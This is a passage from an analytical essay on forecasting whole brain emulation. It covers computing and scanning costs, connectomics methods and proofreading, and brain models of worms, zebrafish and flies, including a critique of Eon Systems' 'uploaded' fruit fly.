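The budget leaves out scanning, which may cost more than the computer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the microscope parts alone would cost $1 billion to $2 billion to scan a human brain in one year.

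Hardware, however, may be less of an obstacle than the model implies. The same essay estimates that a real-time human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost $250 million to $1 billion, which the best-funded projects in Sandberg's model could already afford. Schons likewise thinks the main difficulty is getting enough biological data. If they are right, neuroscience or scanning will probably arrive last, and a large overshoot is more likely than the model suggests. This depends heavily on the level of detail the emulation needs, however, as the essay's estimate is at most 10^18 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of the roadmap's figure for level 5.

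The paper may also contain a mistake in units. Sandberg says a level 7 emulation needs roughly 10^27 MIPS, but the roadmap's figure for level 7 is 10^26 FLOP/s, which is only about 10^20 MIPS. The mistake may be only in the text, but if the simulation also mixed up the units, its computing requirement was about a million times too high and its hardware dates are much too late.

The model's largest omission is AI that does research. Suppose that in the invented run AGI arrives in 2036 and completes both the scanning technology and the neuroscience by 2038. The hardware isn't affordable until 2058, so emulation arrives only nine years earlier than it would without AGI, with almost no overshoot. If the essay's lower estimate of computing needs is right, the same AGI could bring the date forward to 2038. How much AI changes the date therefore depends partly on how much computing it takes to emulate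 a brain, unless AI also makes computing much cheaper.

### Bottlenecks the model could miss

Because emulation must wait for the slowest technology, adding another requirement to the model can delay the date but not bring it forward. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation needs, and that the others may include hard-to-spot bottlenecks. The 2008 roadmap lists 20 capabilities, from preserving tissue to simulating a body, and Sandberg's model reduces them to three dates.

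If three independent technologies each have a 90% chance of being ready by a certain year, the chance that all three are ready is 73%. For 20 such technologies, it is 12%. But the real technologies aren't independent. Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to develop in clusters, with better microscopes encouraging better image processing and vice versa, and they saw no obvious bottleneck. So 12% is too low, but a model with only three dates is probably too optimistic.

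Alstott also argued that even noisy forecasts can reveal likely bottlenecks, and that finding them early shows researchers which work would bring emulation forward. In the invented run, each year saved in neuroscience would bring the arrival date forward until hardware became the bottleneck, but perfecting the scanner five years sooner would not change the date.

Eth and colleagues, writing in the same period, reached almost the same date as Sandberg by a different method. They built four scenarios from the two factors they found most uncertain: in-brain probes and whether the culture around emulation becomes cooperative or competitive. In the scenario they judged most likely, emulation exists by 2063 and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. This is weak support for Sandberg's 2064, since the most likely of four scenarios can still have a probability well under 50%.

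The two forecasts also rely on different technology. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) repeated that emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes. Much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells and synapses, and images of dead tissue show structure but not activity. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed to fill that gap by experimenting on neurons in the laboratory and refining the model until it fit the results. Eth doubted this would work, because cells may behave differently in a dish than in a living brain.

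Eth makes a convincing case against relying on a wiring diagram alone, but his case for probes is less convincing, because researchers might learn the general rules from recordings in living animals and then apply them to a scan of a dead human brain. If he is right, though, Sandberg's ten years for scanning are too few, because the comparison with the genome project assumes an instrument that mainly needs scaling up, and the probes have not been invented.

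## Scanning a human brain: methods, cost and speed

Sandberg's model allows about ten years from the start of serious work to learn how to scan a human brain. Microscopes can already resolve single synapses, so the main problem is scale. The largest brain anyone has mapped completely is a fruit fly's, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. At today's speeds, one electron microscope would take about 190,000 years to image a human brain. Software would then trace the 86 billion neurons, and people would have to correct its mistakes.

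### Making a connectome

Once the brain is fixed, technicians stain it with heavy metals to make cell membranes visible under an electron microscope, and then slice it. Some microscopes instead image the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and image the new surface.

The images have to be very sharp. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers usually ask for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. The choice greatly affects cost, because a brain contains eight times as many 10-nanometre voxels as 20-nanometre ones.

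Software has to align the images and then trace each neuron through them. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one. Even very rare errors add up over a long axon. At 20 nanometres per image, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software makes an error once in every 100,000 images, it has a 61% chance of tracing that axon correctly. For an axon one centimetre long, the chance is 0.7%. Some human axons are much longer still, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

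Correcting these errors by hand, known as proofreading, takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours for a large neuron from a mouse's cortex. The female fly brain map of 2024 took about 33 person-years of proofreading, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*.

### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

Nearly every connectome so far has come from electron microscopes. The main alternative is expansion microscopy, in which technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish points closer together than about 250 nanometres, but after a 20-fold expansion it can distinguish points that were originally 12 or 13 nanometres apart.

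LICONN, a method published in 2025, was the first demonstration that this works well enough to trace every neuron in a piece of tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it was about as accurate as the best electron microscopy, though people still had to proofread the result.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | About 10 nanometres | About 20 nanometres sideways, 50 in depth |
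| Speed of one microscope | 100 to 200 million voxels per second | 17 million voxels per second |
| Molecular information | Very little | Any protein for which there is a suitable antibody |
| Price of one microscope | $0.5 million to $10 million | A few hundred thousand dollars |

The third row may matter most, because a working model needs some of this chemistry. Fluorescent antibodies can mark chosen proteins in expanded tissue. The LICONN team used them to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, which electron microscopy often misses. The team also trained software to predict where some synaptic proteins were from the shape of the tissue alone, which could reduce the number of stains a large scan needs.

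LICONN has a much shorter record, however. Its demonstration covered about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and nobody has tried expansion on anything close to the size of a human brain. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24-fold would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes. Technicians would have to cut the brain up before expanding it and keep the expansion consistent across a huge number of pieces.

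### The cost per neuron

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Schons puts the cost per neuron at about $214 for the fruit fly and $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish, but more than $1,000 for mice, whose neurons are larger and branch more. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about $0.01 per neuron.

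The price fell from $16,500 to $100 in 39 years, halving about every 5.3 years. If that continued, it would fall from $100 to $0.01 by about 2095. Starting from $1,000, which is more realistic for a mammal, it would take until about 2113. This is a crude trend, because it compares different animals and starts with a worm whose neurons people traced by hand. Still, it shows that a $1 billion human map before 2100 needs progress at least as fast as in the past, and probably faster.

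In June 2026, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of an adult fly's entire central nervous system, including the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2026) followed in September with a similar map of a male fly, containing 166,691 proofread neurons. These maps should help with emulating a fly, because researchers can now follow signals from the eyes to the legs. They are weaker evidence about mammals, since a mouse brain has 420 times as many neurons as the male fly's central nervous system.

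Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest finished scan of mouse tissue that shows synapses covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and people have fully proofread only about 2% of the neurons in the scan. The largest human sample, which surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy, is also about one cubic millimetre. Software found about 16,000 cells in it. When the team released the data, it had proofread 104 of them, spending more than three and a half hours on each. The SYNAPSE consortium plans to image an entire human brain with X-rays, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show individual synapses.

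### The 2023 mouse estimate

In the best-known estimate for a whole mammalian brain, *Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the British research charity Wellcome, put manual proofreading of a mouse connectome at about 100,000 person-years. According to Schons, imaging with 20 electron microscopes over five years would cost $200 million to $300 million, proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

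Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons. Payne says that proofreading accounts for over 95% of the total, but on these numbers its share is between 86% and 95%.

Even $21 billion may have been too low for the methods of the time. For a mouse's 70 million neurons, that is $300 each, and the lower estimate is $100 each. Schons puts the actual price at over $1,000 per neuron, or more than $70 billion in total. Published prices often refer to the hardest neurons to trace, which probably explains part of the gap.

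### What has changed since 2023

The biggest change is in proofreading. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, software that proposes many ways to join the fragments of a neuron. A second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then rejects combinations that don't look like real cells. With PATHFINDER, a person can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

This is about a 27-fold improvement on Wellcome's estimate that proofreading a mouse brain would take 100,000 person-years, which works out to 2,500 cubic microns an hour at 2,000 working hours a year. Schons calls it an 84-fold improvement because he takes Wellcome's estimate to imply 800 cubic microns an hour. A 27-fold improvement would cut the proofreading to about 3,700 person-years, or $260 million to $780 million at the labour costs Wellcome's figures imply, which is similar to the cost of imaging.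 Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the result comes from high-quality images and may not carry over to other data.

At the same rate, proofreading a map of a human brain would take about nine million person-years, which would cost about $180 billion even if proofreaders earned only $10 an hour. Mapping a human brain therefore requires software that makes far fewer mistakes than PATHFINDER, so that people need to check only a tiny fraction of its work.

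E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers give neurons genes for random combinations of 18 protein tags, then expand the tissue and stain for one set of tags after another. Each tag is either present or absent, so there are 2^18 (262,144) possible "barcodes". Software that loses track of an axon at a damaged slice can search for the same barcode on the other side. Payne, writing for E11 Bio in December 2024, predicted that barcodes and cheaper microscopes would cut the cost of a mouse brain map 100-fold and make one possible within five years.

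Barcodes are much less promising for human uploads. Neurons have to make the tags while they are alive, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying, and the method can't help with brains that are already in storage. Getting the genes to every cell is hard even in animals. Zanichelli and colleagues mention an injected virus that reaches 5% to 20% of brain cells. A generic human emulation would have the same problem because it also needs at least one human map. PATHFINDER avoids this problem because it works on images of ordinary tissue.

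Public funders are moving more slowly than E11 Bio hopes to. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started its BRAIN CONNECTS programme in 2023. The programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map, though not the map itself, by 2033. As of late 2025, researchers were working towards scanning volumes of 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain. Wellcome's target was a mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years, so between 2033 and 2038. Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, which would require the map near the start of that range or earlier. He thinks the new methods could produce it in about five years for $100 million.

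### From a mouse to a human

If proofreading becomes nearly free, imaging will be the next obstacle. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, which is 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nanometres. A fast electron microscope with 91 beams manages about 2 × 10^8 voxels per second once one allows for downtime and changing samples:

5 × 10^17 ÷ (2 × 10^8) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years

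Twenty microscopes could therefore finish in four years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running for ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years. The two figures agree well, since an average speed of about 130 million voxels per second would give the higher one.

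The LICONN demonstration of expansion microscopy imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope working all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres. That is slower than electron microscopy, but LICONN used a standard microscope not designed for speed. Some existing light microscopes record voxels 56 times faster.

| Method | Volume per microscope-year | Mouse brain | Human brain |
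|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 6 mm³ | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 1.3 mm³ | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | 75 mm³ | 7 | 16,000 |

The approach in the last row would make scanning much cheaper. With 3,200 suitable microscopes, a human brain could be scanned in five years. At about $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost $560 million to $800 million. Scaling up Wellcome's imaging budget for a mouse brain to a human brain gives $480 billion to $720 billion, although that covers more than the microscopes.

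Nobody has done what the last row describes. The fast microscopes reach that speed at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron, and researchers have yet to combine them with tissue prepared as in LICONN. The comparison also slightly favors expansion microscopy, because its voxels are 2.4 times larger than those in the electron microscopy calculation. The 16,000 microscope-years cover only one pass. If the scan has to record enough proteins to require five rounds of staining and imaging, the total rises to 80,000.

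Storage is expensive too. At 10 nanometres, the raw images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which is more than a tenth of Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of the world's digital storage. They report that software can compress such images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace. Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. Multiplying that by 2,400 for a human brain and dividing by 128 for compression gives about $19 billion. A project could save money by extracting the wiring and deleting the images, but then it couldn't go back for details that turned out to matter.

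### Reconciling Schons's two figures

In the same article, Schons says the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and the first human emulation tens of billions. These estimates conflict, because an emulation needs a connectome as well as recordings, modelling and computing.

The two figures differ because they assume different prices. Schons gets $100 billion by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000, assuming that proofreading is almost fully automated but that microscopes and storage stay at current prices. The emulation would come in the late 2040s, when he presumably expects microscopes and storage to be cheaper. If it cost $40 billion and half of that went on the map, the cost of the map would have to fall by 80% by about 2048. It would need to halve every nine or ten years, which is slower than the past trend.

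However, $100 billion is probably too low a starting point. The factor of 1,000 is close to the ratio of neuron counts, but the cost of imaging depends on volume, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. In his guide, Schons budgets $150 million to $250 million to set up a mouse project and $30 million to $90 million for each map. Multiplying the total for setup and one map by 2,400 gives $430 billion to $820 billion for the first human map. To get from $430 billion to $20 billion by 2048, the cost would have to halve every five years, about as fast as in the past. This is plausible if expansion microscopy gets its faster optics. But the calculation already assumes almost no proofreading, so all the savings would have to come from imaging, storage and handling tissue.

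Schons expects each human map after the first to cost tens of billions, so the first emulation could also cost that much if another project had already bought the microscopes. Society would still have had to pay for the first map.

### What the forecasts assume about scanning

Any forecast of a human emulation this century assumes that imaging and storage costs will keep falling for decades and that software will take over almost all proofreading. The assumption about proofreading looks safer than it did in 2023, and AI that automates research in general would make it safer still. The assumption about costs depends more on physical equipment, and the most optimistic estimate relies on a combination of methods that nobody has demonstrated.

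Someone also has to be willing to pay for the scan. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in the past ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. A $100 billion map would cost more than 12 times as much. The Human Genome Project, which Sandberg used as his model for how long scanning would take, cost roughly $10 billion, and governments could expect medical benefits from it. A budget of that size could cover a mouse connectome, which also offers some prospect of medical benefits, so the NIH and Wellcome are already funding work towards one. A human connectome will probably need either a much lower price or a funder who specifically wants an emulation.

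Finally, the forecasts assume that the scan will capture the right molecules, whichever those turn out to be. If the scan misses an important protein, a project to build a generic emulation can scan another brain, at great expense, but a project to upload a particular person can't try again, because the scan has destroyed the only brain it could use.

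## Turning a brain map into a working model

Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a worm emulation that the field accepts. To turn a wiring diagram, or connectome, into a working model, researchers also need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strong each synapse is and whether it excites or inhibits, how the brain's chemistry alters all this, and how the connections change with experience.

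### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome is essentially a large table of numbers, as Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). The entry in row i and column j is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if those synapses are inhibitory. The table doesn't show how much current a synapse passes, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires.

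The simplest common model of a neuron, called "leaky integrate-and-fire", shows why these numbers matter. Input pushes the neuron's voltage up, and the voltage leaks back towards a resting level. If it reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires and resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for a fruit fly:

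dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is currently receiving. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. Each arriving spike adds 0.275 millivolts to g for every excitatory synapse in the connection, or subtracts the same amount for every inhibitory one. The neuron fires at −45 millivolts, 7 millivolts above rest.

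In these equations, one spike through 100 excitatory synapses raises a neuron's voltage by at most 4.3 millivolts, so the neuron doesn't fire unless two such spikes arrive at almost the same time. If real synapses were two-thirds stronger than in the model, a single spike would be enough, and a neuron with the same wiring would relay every signal instead of detecting coincidences.

The synapse counts are the only numbers in this model that come from the map. Software predicts from the electron microscope images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The remaining numbers come from earlier experiments and models or from fitting. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 adjustable parameters. At 100 per neuron, a model of a human brain would have 8.6 trillion parameters.

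A map also misses signals that don't travel through synapses. Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that drift between cells and can link two neurons that share no synapse. They change how neurons behave, sometimes within seconds and sometimes over hours. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors.

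### From milliseconds to days

Neuroscientists understand what neurons do over milliseconds much better than what they do over days.

| Timescale | What happens | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Neurons fire, and signals cross synapses | Good equations, though most cells lack measured parameters |
| Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | Good for the types of synapse that researchers have studied |
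| Seconds to hours | Neuropeptides, hormones and other chemicals change how cells respond | Patchy, with few sensors to track the chemicals |
| Minutes to days | Synapses change strength lastingly, often with newly made proteins | Rules known for a few types of synapse |
| Days to years | Neurons grow new connections and lose old ones | Poor |

Part of the reason is that slow changes are hard to observe. Whole-brain recordings usually last minutes or hours, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on plasticity in larval zebrafish, whose transparent brains are among the easiest to observe. In one fly experiment, researchers recorded for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week but could follow only a few neurons. Fixed tissue can't provide the missing data either, because it shows the state of the synapses at one moment, not the rules by which they were changing.

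A project could leave out plasticity and run an emulation with frozen connections. If everything else were accurate, the emulation would keep the person's knowledge, old memories and skills. It could probably hold a short conversation, because neurons can retain information for some seconds by continuing to fire. This is uncertain because brief changes in synapses, which a strictly frozen model would lack, may also contribute to short-term memory.

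A frozen upload could not remember a conversation once its attention had moved on. The nearest human case is Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but could still talk, reason and recall much of his earlier life. The upload would be worse off because it would not improve at anything with practice, while Molaison got better at new motor tasks even though he didn't remember practising them.

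Such an upload might still be useful for short tasks if its owner restarted it from the same saved state each time, but it could not learn a new job. Freezing also removes the adjustments that living neurons make over hours and days to keep their activity within a normal range. Without them, a small imbalance between excitation and inhibition could silence parts of the model or push them into something like a seizure.

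### Inferring function from structure

The most direct way to set a model's parameters would be to record every neuron in the brain it copies, but this is not currently possible in mammals. Optical methods can follow about a million neurons in a mouse 20 times per second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons calculates that a complete recording would need 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse, 700 times as many, and 17.2 trillion for a human, 860,000 times as many. A living brain also has to be recorded as it works, through bone and blood and without harming it, whereas fixed tissue can be imaged over years.

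Researchers building a human emulation therefore have to infer most of what its neurons do from what they look like. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn the rules linking structure to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply them to larger brains that they can only map. This will work only if the visible structure contains the necessary information, researchers can learn to read it, and rules from worms, fish and flies carry over to people, at least with the help of partial recordings from mammals.

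The first of these conditions is already in doubt if the map shows only wiring. Shiu and colleagues cite studies of worms and of a small group of neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach, in which connectivity narrowed the possible explanations of how the circuit worked but did not identify the right one. Expansion microscopy can produce maps that include proteins, which should narrow the possibilities further. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 were also less confident in emulations built without recordings from the same brain.

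A wiring map can still greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. In a fly, only about 0.01% of possible pairs of neurons share a synapse. If unconnected neurons rarely affect each other directly, researchers can measure how strongly neurons influence one another by testing about 2 million pairs instead of 20 billion. Neuropeptides weaken that assumption because they can carry signals between neurons that don't share a synapse, and results from the worm show how wrong it can be.

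### The worm

The 1986 connectome combined data from several worms and included about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. Recording neural activity has been harder, and the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

In 2023 a team used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons influenced each other through chemicals released outside synapses. This is the best direct evidence that predictions from a perfect wiring diagram can be wrong. The result may apply less strongly to mammals, because worms may be unusually dependent on such chemical signals and many of their neurons respond in a graded way instead of firing spikes.

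OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the body and get no feedback from it. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added that feedback. Its 136 model neurons steer a simulated worm along the zigzag path that real worms take towards food. The researchers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings, but didn't require each synapse to match its known neurotransmitter. The model might therefore produce the right movement through a different mechanism from a real worm's, in which case it would be a simulation and not an emulation.

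Another 2024 project trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The best of them predicted a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, based on how quickly errors fell as data was added.

Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* sets a reasonable standard for success. The simulated worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real worm would, and its behavior should not drift further from a real worm's over time. No current model comes close, and none that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

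The failure to emulate the worm, which critics often cite as proof that emulation is misguided, shows that a connectome isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about whether a well-funded project with the right data would succeed, because no one has run such a project. In 2023 researchers proposed one that would systematically stimulate every neuron to learn what it does, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues for also mapping the worm's molecules and working out their effects with computer models of proteins. If a project like this produced complete data and the model still failed, that would be much stronger evidence against emulation than the past 40 years have provided.

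### The zebrafish

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so it is the only vertebrate in which researchers can watch most of the brain at once. The ZAPBench benchmark, released in 2025, contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish. The fish had its head fixed but could move its tail in response to moving patterns, flashes and other scenes in nine tests. Modellers receive part of the recording and must predict the activity that follows. They must also predict activity in one of the nine tests without training on it.

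One of the first models tested on the benchmark was trained directly on the video, without any wiring data. It predicted the next moment fairly well but did worse further ahead. Training it on two other fish first did not help.

The same team also imaged this fish's brain with an electron microscope, and in late 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome in about a year. Researchers could then run a more important test by giving one model the wiring, withholding it from another, and measuring how much better the first predicts the fish's activity. A large improvement would be good evidence that structure reveals function in vertebrates. But the activity recordings can't show what happens at the level of spikes, because they captured only about one image per second, and the fastest neurons fire roughly a hundred times per second.

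In a smaller study, researchers built a simple model of about 3,000 neurons that help control eye movements, taking the connection strengths from one fish's wiring. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This suggests that wiring can predict typical behaviour across individuals, which is what a generic emulation needs.

### The 2024 fly model

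The best evidence for what wiring can do comes from the model by Shiu and colleagues. It includes 127,400 neurons from the female fly connectome, all following the equations above with the same parameters. The researchers fitted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, which they chose so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps a fly extend its proboscis, the tube through which it eats.

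The model was fitted to make MN9 fire in response to sugar, as it does in real flies, so that result doesn't test the model. The researchers then shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 shuffled versions. Refitting the constant for each shuffled brain would have been fairer, but the difference is still striking.

They also tested the model on live flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would do nothing, four had some effect. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Since only 14 types had any effect, guessing "nothing" every time would have been right 87% of the time, but the model found 10 of those 14 with just one false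 alarm.

Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, the model was right 91% of the time. Without this screen, its accuracy was 84%.

Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that activating them would suppress feeding unless the fly tasted a lot of sugar, and experiments confirmed both parts. In a separate circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first would activate it strongly, which was also correct. The fitted constant came from feeding, so the grooming results are a more independent test.

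The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by switching off another inhibitory cell. This may be because all neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also missed Usnea, which real flies need for feeding. When the researchers disabled a gene for processing neuropeptides in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced, so the cells probably work through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

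Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong. Even strong sugar stimulation activated only 455 neurons, or 0.4% of the model. The results show that a wiring map with crude model neurons can reproduce short, well-defined reflexes. They provide little evidence about the rest of the brain, or about learning, moods and hunger, which the model omits.

### Eon Systems and the "uploaded" fly

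In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself, and ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Shiu, the lead author of the 2024 model, is Eon's head of engineering. The demonstration combined that model with a model of the fly's visual system and an existing virtual body, NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints.

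Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the brain model and the simulated body work together. When the fly has virtual dust on its antennae, the program activates the touch neurons that would sense dust in a real fly. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and signals spread through the connectome. Next, the program checks a few output neurons that the team chose by hand. Two control turning, another controls forward speed, others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. If the grooming neurons are active, the program makes the body groom. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, what it senses changes, and the cycle repeats.

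Controllers in the virtual body, not the brain model, work out how to move the six legs. They were already trained to imitate the movements of real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into movement, and the demonstration includes none of them. It also reads only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a fly's brain. The visual activity shown in the video hardly affects what the virtual fly does, and Eon calls it somewhat "decorative".

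*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks later, argues that the video would look much the same if a simple script replaced the connectome. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even noisy or badly timed signals into a convincing step, so the video can hide a brain model's errors. The foundation makes this criticism even though it promotes research on brain emulation.

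A team at the University of Washington made the same point by connecting a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and using reinforcement learning to train a network between the two. The combined system learned to walk on six legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia research campus, says that a random network connected to a body the way Eon's was might also produce a walking fly.

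The details differ. Eon says it chose the links between brain and body partly by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. It has not published the obvious comparison, the same demonstration with shuffled wiring. Shiu and colleagues ran that test on the brain model without a body, and the real wiring performed much better. The wiring therefore probably helps determine when the virtual fly feeds and grooms, but it does not contribute to how the fly moves.

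Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that fly wiring suits a fly's body. They gave a virtual fly's controller the structure of the whole-brain connectome and trained it by reinforcement learning. It learned to move the fly with less training than networks with other structures. This makes the connectome a good starting point for learning, but training changes how the network behaves, so a controller that makes the virtual fly walk well may work quite differently from a fly's brain.

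Andregg's announcement also said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The number appears to come from the 2024 paper, where it was the share of correct predictions in experiments on feeding and grooming. It doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Eon was open about most of the limits. Andregg said in the announcement that the fly can't form long-term memories. The company wrote in its technical post that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, that the links between brain and body are somewhat arbitrary, and that the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Shiu told The Transmitter that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

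Andregg replied to the critics that uploading comes in different levels. That has some merit, because a model can copy more or less of a brain. But *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that on this view the 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, as is any model that uses real anatomy. An upload would have to keep the original's memories, and nobody has tried to show that Eon's fly kept any. It may not even meet Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for a minimal emulation. It has over 90% of the brain's neurons, but the central model treats them all as identical except for whether they excite or inhibit.

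Modelers will soon be less able to blame the missing nerve cord, because the male fly connectome includes it. By mid-September 2026, people online were using that map to make virtual flies play video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found that most didn't run a full loop from the senses through the connectome to movement. The creator of one demonstration, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said the fly had learned a single track and couldn't play others.

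### Past promises

The field has a poor record of predicting dates. In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in a talk that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. He had started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail. In 2015 the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's cortex, fewer than one for every two million in a human brain. Much of the model's wiring was a statistical reconstruction. According to Prosthetic Gods' *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, Blue Brain ended in 2024 without a model of a whole mouse brain.

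The Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, began in 2013 with funding from the European Union. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. The project replaced its leadership the following year and then put more emphasis on shared data and software. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent around €600 million and produced brain atlases and computing tools, but no working model of the human brain.

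Eon aims to emulate a mouse within two years, or by March 2028 counting from the fly announcement. It is very unlikely to succeed by then if the wiring of the whole brain must be mapped from a real mouse. The NIH programme aims to scan only a small part of a mouse brain by 2028, and researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect a complete map to take another 10 to 15 years. Eon could still release a mouse-sized model with mostly inferred wiring, which would be closer to what Blue Brain did.

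The web edition of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 argues that Blue Brain's record is a poor guide to the future, because the project began before there were reconstructed insect brains or rich recordings. It overstates the case by claiming that not even a worm model existed then. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a model of worm movement from 1991. The main point is still fair, because Markram's teams had to guess most of their wiring and fly researchers no longer do. But the data needed to model mouse and human brains are still missing, so the old failures remain relevant to forecasts for those species.

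### How much error a brain can tolerate

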